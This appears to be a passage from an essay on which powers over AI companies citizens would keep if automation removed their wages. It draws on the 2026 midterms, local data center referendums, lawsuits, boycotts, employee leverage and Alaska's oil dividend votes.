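| Dividend from a public fund | Legislators or the fund's managers, unless the constitution protects the payment | Many votes, though anger at Alaska's 2016 cut did not restore the old formula | Usually residence | The fund survives, but people can't sell their part |
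| Company payment or free service | The company's board | Bad publicity and lost customers; lawsuits only if there is a contract | Whatever the company chooses | Nothing from the company |
| Shares each person owns | The company can stop dividends for all shareholders; the state can tax or seize shares | Angry investors for the company; lawsuits and votes for the state | None after the transfer, unless the law limits sales | The value of the shares, if people can sell them |
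| Share of computing power | Whoever runs the machines | Lawsuits if people hold a legal right; otherwise mostly lost users | The operator's terms of use | Money from earlier sales |

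## Which powers to oversee AI would survive the loss of wages?

Even people with a secure income need some way to make governments and AI companies change what they do. In 2026 Americans voted on AI in national and local elections, banned data centers from their towns, sued OpenAI and deleted its app. None of this involved refusing to work, so many of these powers might survive the loss of wages. But wages support some of them indirectly, for example by paying for local government.

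### The midterm elections

People can vote without having a job. In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress after candidates of both parties had campaigned on AI. According to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (WilmerHale, 2026), a law firm's briefing for companies, the main concerns were job losses, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centers, and children's use of chatbots. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes an analysis that found that Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran ads against technology companies or data centers.

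In a New York Times/Siena poll, fewer than 0.5% of respondents named AI or data centers as the most important issue for their vote, according to *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Yet 56% of voters in an NBC exit poll called data centers a major or even crucial factor in their vote for Congress, according to *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities* (Kansas Press Association, 2026). Both results can be true because the first poll asked only for the most important issue. A voter who worries most about prices would name prices in that poll, but could still call data centers a major factor in the other because she blames them for her electricity bill. Hashim (2026) concludes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI probably decided people's votes only in certain local races and ballot measures.

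Money from the AI industry did little to change the outcome. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes AI regulation, started with more than $100 million from technology investors and OpenAI's Greg Brockman (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). It lost the only competitive race it entered on election day, while groups that favor AI safety did well. This supports Boix's view that elections can restrain owners, but most of these voters had wages, and fear of losing them was one of the main campaign issues. People who had already lost their jobs would still have electricity bills and children to worry about, but they might care more about the size of the payments replacing their wages.

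Many people who did not vote on AI still want tighter control of it. Polls have repeatedly found that most Americans worry about AI and want more regulation, according to The New Republic.

From January 2027, the new Democratic majority can use subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents or testify, to find out things that voters cannot. WilmerHale expects Democrats to ask how the military uses AI, how the Commerce Department approves exports of AI chips, and how companies test their models before release. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists the inquiries that lawmakers have promised, including one into the chipmaker Nvidia. Voters without jobs could give Congress the same power. But Morrison Foerster's *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026) points out that subpoenas are hard to enforce and that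 committees usually prefer to negotiate.

New laws are less certain than new investigations. Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill in early 2027 requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models, although President Trump would have to sign it. The journalist Casey Newton is more cautious, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). After 2016, Congress debated social media but passed no meaningful regulation, leaving regulation mostly to judges and juries.

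Parties may also become less critical of AI when they govern. In the 33 parliaments that Chueri and Törnberg studied, speakers from governing parties were more likely than opposition speakers to describe AI as an opportunity and to favor its adoption. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for country, year and type of party. They did not track individual parties as they entered government, so they cannot show that governing changed anyone's views.

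### Local votes on data centers

On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers and sided against the data centers in 40 of them. The counts in the table come from Bonatesta (2026), *Voters favored limiting data center development*.

| What the measure proposed | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A full or partial ban | 17 | Approved |
| A six-month moratorium | 3 | Approved |
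| Zoning rules, voter approval of large projects, or financial guarantees from developers | 5 | Approved |
| A non-binding statement against data centers | 2 | Approved |
| A non-binding statement in favor of them | 7 | Rejected |
| Opening land to data centers, or keeping a village's negotiating terms with a developer | 6 | Rejected |
| Stricter review of large developments in Harwood, North Dakota | 1 | Rejected |

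Towns could still refuse to host data centers even if no resident had a job, and together their refusals can have a large effect. Hashim quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the data center capacity planned in the United States.

A town can block a data center but cannot inspect the AI models that would run there. Newton notes that companies can move their data centers to other states or countries. A state government can also overrule a town. Voters in Denton, Texas, banned fracking in 2014, and the next year the state legislature took away cities' power to ban it.

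Wages matter to local votes because they help pay for local government. Ohio had 21 of the 41 data center measures covered in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026), and its cities get much of their revenue from a local tax on earnings. If those earnings disappeared, a city might need a data center's taxes to keep its fire stations open. Residents could still vote against the project, but rejecting it would then mean cuts to their own services unless the state replaced the lost revenue.

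Harwood's measure was closer to oversight than most of the bans. *Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that residents learned of a planned data center about three weeks before construction began in September 2025. The mayors of Harwood and nearby Fargo had signed nondisclosure agreements with the developer, Applied Digital, in July. Michael Swartz, a software developer in the town, formed a group with other residents and drafted rules for future projects. *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) explains that the measure would have required the city to get an independent technical review, publish more information, hold a hearing and give written reasons before approving a large development.

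Voters rejected the rules by 325 to 105. Harwood's mayor, who opposed them, disputes that the vote was only about data centers, and Applied Digital says it already holds more public meetings than the law requires. The result in a town of about 940 people isn't enough to show that voters generally prefer bans to closer scrutiny. But bans are easier to explain than review procedures, which could make it harder to win public support for inspecting AI.

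Organizing a petition can also be legally risky. In Emporia, Kansas, two residents who campaigned for a data center ban became defendants when a city commissioner sued to block a separate petition to remove officials. Even residents who expect to win such a case might worry about legal fees, especially if they live on a fixed payment and can't earn more to cover them.

### Courts, the press and customers

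In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT harms minors. Voters elect most attorneys general and taxpayers fund their offices, so people do not need wages to be represented in these suits. Private lawsuits can depend on the injured person's wages, because American lawyers often take injury cases for a share of the damages, and lost earnings can be a large part of those damages. If a faulty AI system injured someone who had no earnings to lose, the claim might be worth too little for a lawyer to accept. Legislators could avoid this by setting a minimum payment for each violation.

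Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that courts will lose their power over advanced AI, whoever brings the case. Judges decide whether a person or company has acted legally or illegally. An autonomous AI system is not a legal person and is not deterred by punishment, so Veitch thinks its decisions fall outside both categories. He overstates the problem for systems that a company sells or runs, because a court can order the company to change them or pay. His argument is stronger for systems that run on many computers with no one in charge.

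Veitch also cites more practical obstacles. Large companies can move between jurisdictions more easily than regulators can. Governments buy AI for security and surveillance, so they have their own reasons to help companies keep it secret. These obstacles exist while people still earn wages, but a government that relied on AI companies for most of its taxes would have another reason to regulate them lightly.

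Newspapers can tell citizens what officials and companies hide, as the Fargo Forum did when it reported the nondisclosure agreements in Harwood. People on a basic income could still buy subscriptions, and advertisers would still want to reach them. But reporters often learn about secret practices from people who work inside an organization. If AI did most of the organization's work, fewer people would know about such practices and could leak them.

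Customers can refuse to use a product whether or not they work. Many users deleted ChatGPT after OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon, according to The New Republic. Customers' influence depends on how much the company needs them. Anthropic recorded $16.3 billion in revenue and a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford, so it has to please investors as well as customers. A public that lived on transfers funded by those companies' taxes would have even less influence.

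Strikes would lose much more of their force, since most strikers would no longer produce anything that employers needed.

### What staff inside AI companies can still do

AI researchers and engineers have had unusual influence because companies competed to hire them. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and around a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. In 2024 Google fired about 50 employees after protests against a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government, and in 2025 it dropped the weapons promise.

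OpenAI's staff had even more leverage in November 2023. After the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within days. The public did not necessarily benefit, because the employees used their power to defeat the board of a non-profit whose stated duty was to humanity. Many of them also held equity that would have lost value if the company had collapsed.

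A similar threat would probably be less effective now because AI writes most of the leading companies' code. *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic says AI "leads" more than a quarter of its research and development. The research group METR estimates that the pace of AI improvements at Anthropic has doubled in a year, largely because AI has sped up the company's own work (reported in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026). People still lead most of Anthropic's research, so a walkout by nearly everyone would do serious damage. But the company could keep going for longer than OpenAI could have in 2023, and further automation would reduce the damage.

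Employees also have knowledge, which they can use without a mass walkout. Suppose a company hides a failed safety test. Stopping its work might take hundreds of people, but one engineer with the test results can inform a regulator or a journalist. Her power comes from access to the results, so it could last after her labor became easy to replace.

People who criticize AI companies would still need to be able to speak without losing their livelihood. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had told departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned, which for some was most of what they owned. OpenAI dropped the threat after the report. The case shows that shares give people independence only if the company cannot cancel them, and that publicity can sometimes protect critics whose contracts leave them exposed.

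Automation could eventually remove this power too. If AI systems ran the safety tests and wrote the reports, only a few executives might know when a test failed. Legislators could respond by giving outside inspectors the access that employees have now, but they would have to act before the employees left, because inspectors would need help from people who knew where to look.

### Would people vote to restrict their own income?

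Citizens who lived on AI profits might not want to use their remaining powers. Technology stocks fell after the midterms because investors feared that Democratic victories would slow the building of data centers, according to Irwin and colleagues. If most Americans had lived on income from those stocks, they would have had a strong financial reason to vote differently.

Data center developers are already offering residents money. Digital Realty wants to build a data center in De Soto, Kansas, and the planning commission approved the project while residents were petitioning for a ban (Ledonne, 2026, *Second hyper-scale data center moves forward in De Soto*). The company says it is offering each household $1,000 in utility and property tax credits for 10 years (CBS News, *Data center developer offers residents of Kansas town $1,000 each*). In Hazle, Pennsylvania, NorthPoint Development promised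 every household a conditional grant of $10,000, but many residents still said no (TechSpot, *A developer offered every household in a Pennsylvania town $10,000*). Some called the money a bribe (Collins, 2026, *Trump says data centers should pay locals to get them on side*).

The refusals in Hazle are encouraging, but those residents could turn down the money and go on living as before. People who had relied on AI payments for years would risk being unable to pay their rent if they refused.

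Votes in Alaska, where residents receive oil money through the state's Permanent Fund, are some evidence of how people regulate an industry that pays them. In 2014 a narrow majority voted to keep a tax cut for oil producers, and in 2020 about 58% rejected higher taxes on the largest North Slope oil fields. In 2018 about 62% rejected stricter permits for projects that could harm salmon streams, after oil and mining companies campaigned against the measure. Yet in 2014 nearly two-thirds voted to make large mines near Bristol Bay harder to approve, even though part of any state royalties from them would have gone into the Permanent Fund. Bristol Bay has one of the world's largest salmon fisheries, so a mine threatened another source of income.

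These votes cannot isolate the effect of the dividend, because many Alaskans work in the oil industry or for a state government that relies on it, and oil companies spent heavily on the campaigns. Higher oil taxes might even have helped pay for larger dividends, so voters who cared only about their next check could have supported the taxes. Voters seem to have worried more about driving away investment, and people who depended on AI companies could have the same worry.

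Other places have restricted an industry when doing so cost residents less. Most people who voted for Denton's fracking ban received no royalties from the gas under the city. Norway has kept the waters around the Lofoten islands closed to oil drilling, although they may contain valuable reserves. Norwegians benefit from oil through public services and a fund that owns shares in thousands of foreign companies. Few would lose their main income if those waters stayed closed.

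Supporters of shared ownership reply that owners have the right and a reason to supervise a company. Shareholders can vote on directors, and they lose money if an AI accident ruins the company. The New Republic argues that displaced workers should own the machines that replaced them, so that they remain "in the game" instead of just receiving compensation.

An invented example shows when self-interest would be enough for citizens to support a safety law. Suppose each citizen receives $15,000 a year from AI companies, and the law would reduce this by 5%, or $750. Without the law, there is a 4% chance each year of an accident that stops payments for two years, which would cost each citizen $30,000. The law would halve that chance, saving each citizen an average of $600 a year, which is less than the $750 they would give up. If the yearly chance of an accident were 6%, the law would save them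 an average of $900 a year, and they would gain by supporting it.

Her calculation includes only harm to her own income. It leaves out harm to people abroad who receive no dividend, tenants whom an AI system wrongly denies rent assistance, and citizens whom the police watch with the company's software. Surveillance might increase her dividend. Ownership therefore gives people a reason to prevent accidents that hurt the company, but not necessarily abuses that make it money.

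### Free time and AI tools

People without jobs would have more time to follow what governments and companies do with AI. *What is Work For?*, a paper written at the University of Oxford and Google DeepMind, offers some evidence on how they might spend that time. In its survey, 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India said what they value about work and what they would do if they lost their jobs but kept their income.

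Among workers who mainly value their pay, 79% would choose leisure or travel. But 57% of those who value the work itself would volunteer or care for others, as would 51% of those who value the social side of work. These two groups make up a third and nearly a quarter of workers, so at least about three in ten workers overall would volunteer or care for someone. These figures only measure intentions, and caring for a grandchild doesn't involve oversight work such as reading a regulator's report.

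A small group can investigate an AI system on behalf of a whole town, so oversight does not require everyone's free time. In Harwood a few residents got a measure onto the ballot while holding down jobs. People without jobs could do more, and they would not have to worry about being punished by an employer. The New Republic cites research suggesting that an idea spreads to the majority once 10% of people are firmly committed to it, but that figure comes from computer models of how opinions spread, so it is a poor guide to real politics.

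AI tools could help such a group. Before a hearing, a resident could give an AI model a 900-page permit application and ask it to find the noise estimates and compare them with figures from other towns. If the company applying for the permit also owned the model, she would be wise to check the answers with a rival company's model or one she ran herself.

The same AI tools could make officials less willing to listen. In 2017 the US communications regulator received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. AI can now write millions of comments that all look different. Officials who cannot tell which comments come from residents may ignore them all, which would make in-person meetings more valuable.

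### Lost skills and lost status

People who do a job can often tell when a machine does it badly. A housing officer who has assessed rent claims for 20 years may notice that an AI system keeps rejecting families with irregular incomes. If AI takes over the assessments, retired officers could still help tenants check its decisions, but eventually nobody would have the experience to replace them. The New Republic argues that professions are already losing their next generation of workers as companies stop hiring for entry-level jobs.

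Workers may lose skills before they lose their jobs. In a 2025 study of four Polish clinics, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the clinics began using AI. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it. Other changes at the clinics could have contributed. If the effect is real, doctors who rely on AI may become worse at catching its mistakes. Governments could pay people to keep practicing such work, as they already pay soldiers to train in peacetime.

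Workers also lose the organizations that help them act together. The New Republic predicts that today's analysts and programmers will struggle to form a movement because, unlike steelworkers, who shared a workplace and an employer, they lose their jobs one at a time and may never meet. The campaigns against data centers are evidence that people can organize with their neighbors instead. But neighbors can all see a building site, while people wrongly refused loans by an AI system may not know about each other.

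Payments would not replace everything that people value about work. *What is Work For?* finds that one in five workers would keep their jobs even if offered 120% of their pay to leave. Automation has increased support for right-wing populist parties even where governments compensate the losers, and the study suggests that this is because people resent losing purpose and status as well as money. Among workers who expected AI to damage jobs in their industry, those who valued work for reasons other than pay showed the steepest rise in the belief that the political system is "rigged". Overall, though, workers who cared mainly about pay were the most eager to dismantle existing institutions.

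The survey cannot show what people will do after they lose their jobs, and pessimists may simply be gloomy about both AI and politics. Some resentment could help oversight, since people who distrust the authorities have more reason to check what they do. But courts, regulators and legislatures do most of the inspecting, and angry voters may want to dismantle them. A politician could win an election by promising to punish the elites who took people's jobs, then weaken the agencies that inspect AI.
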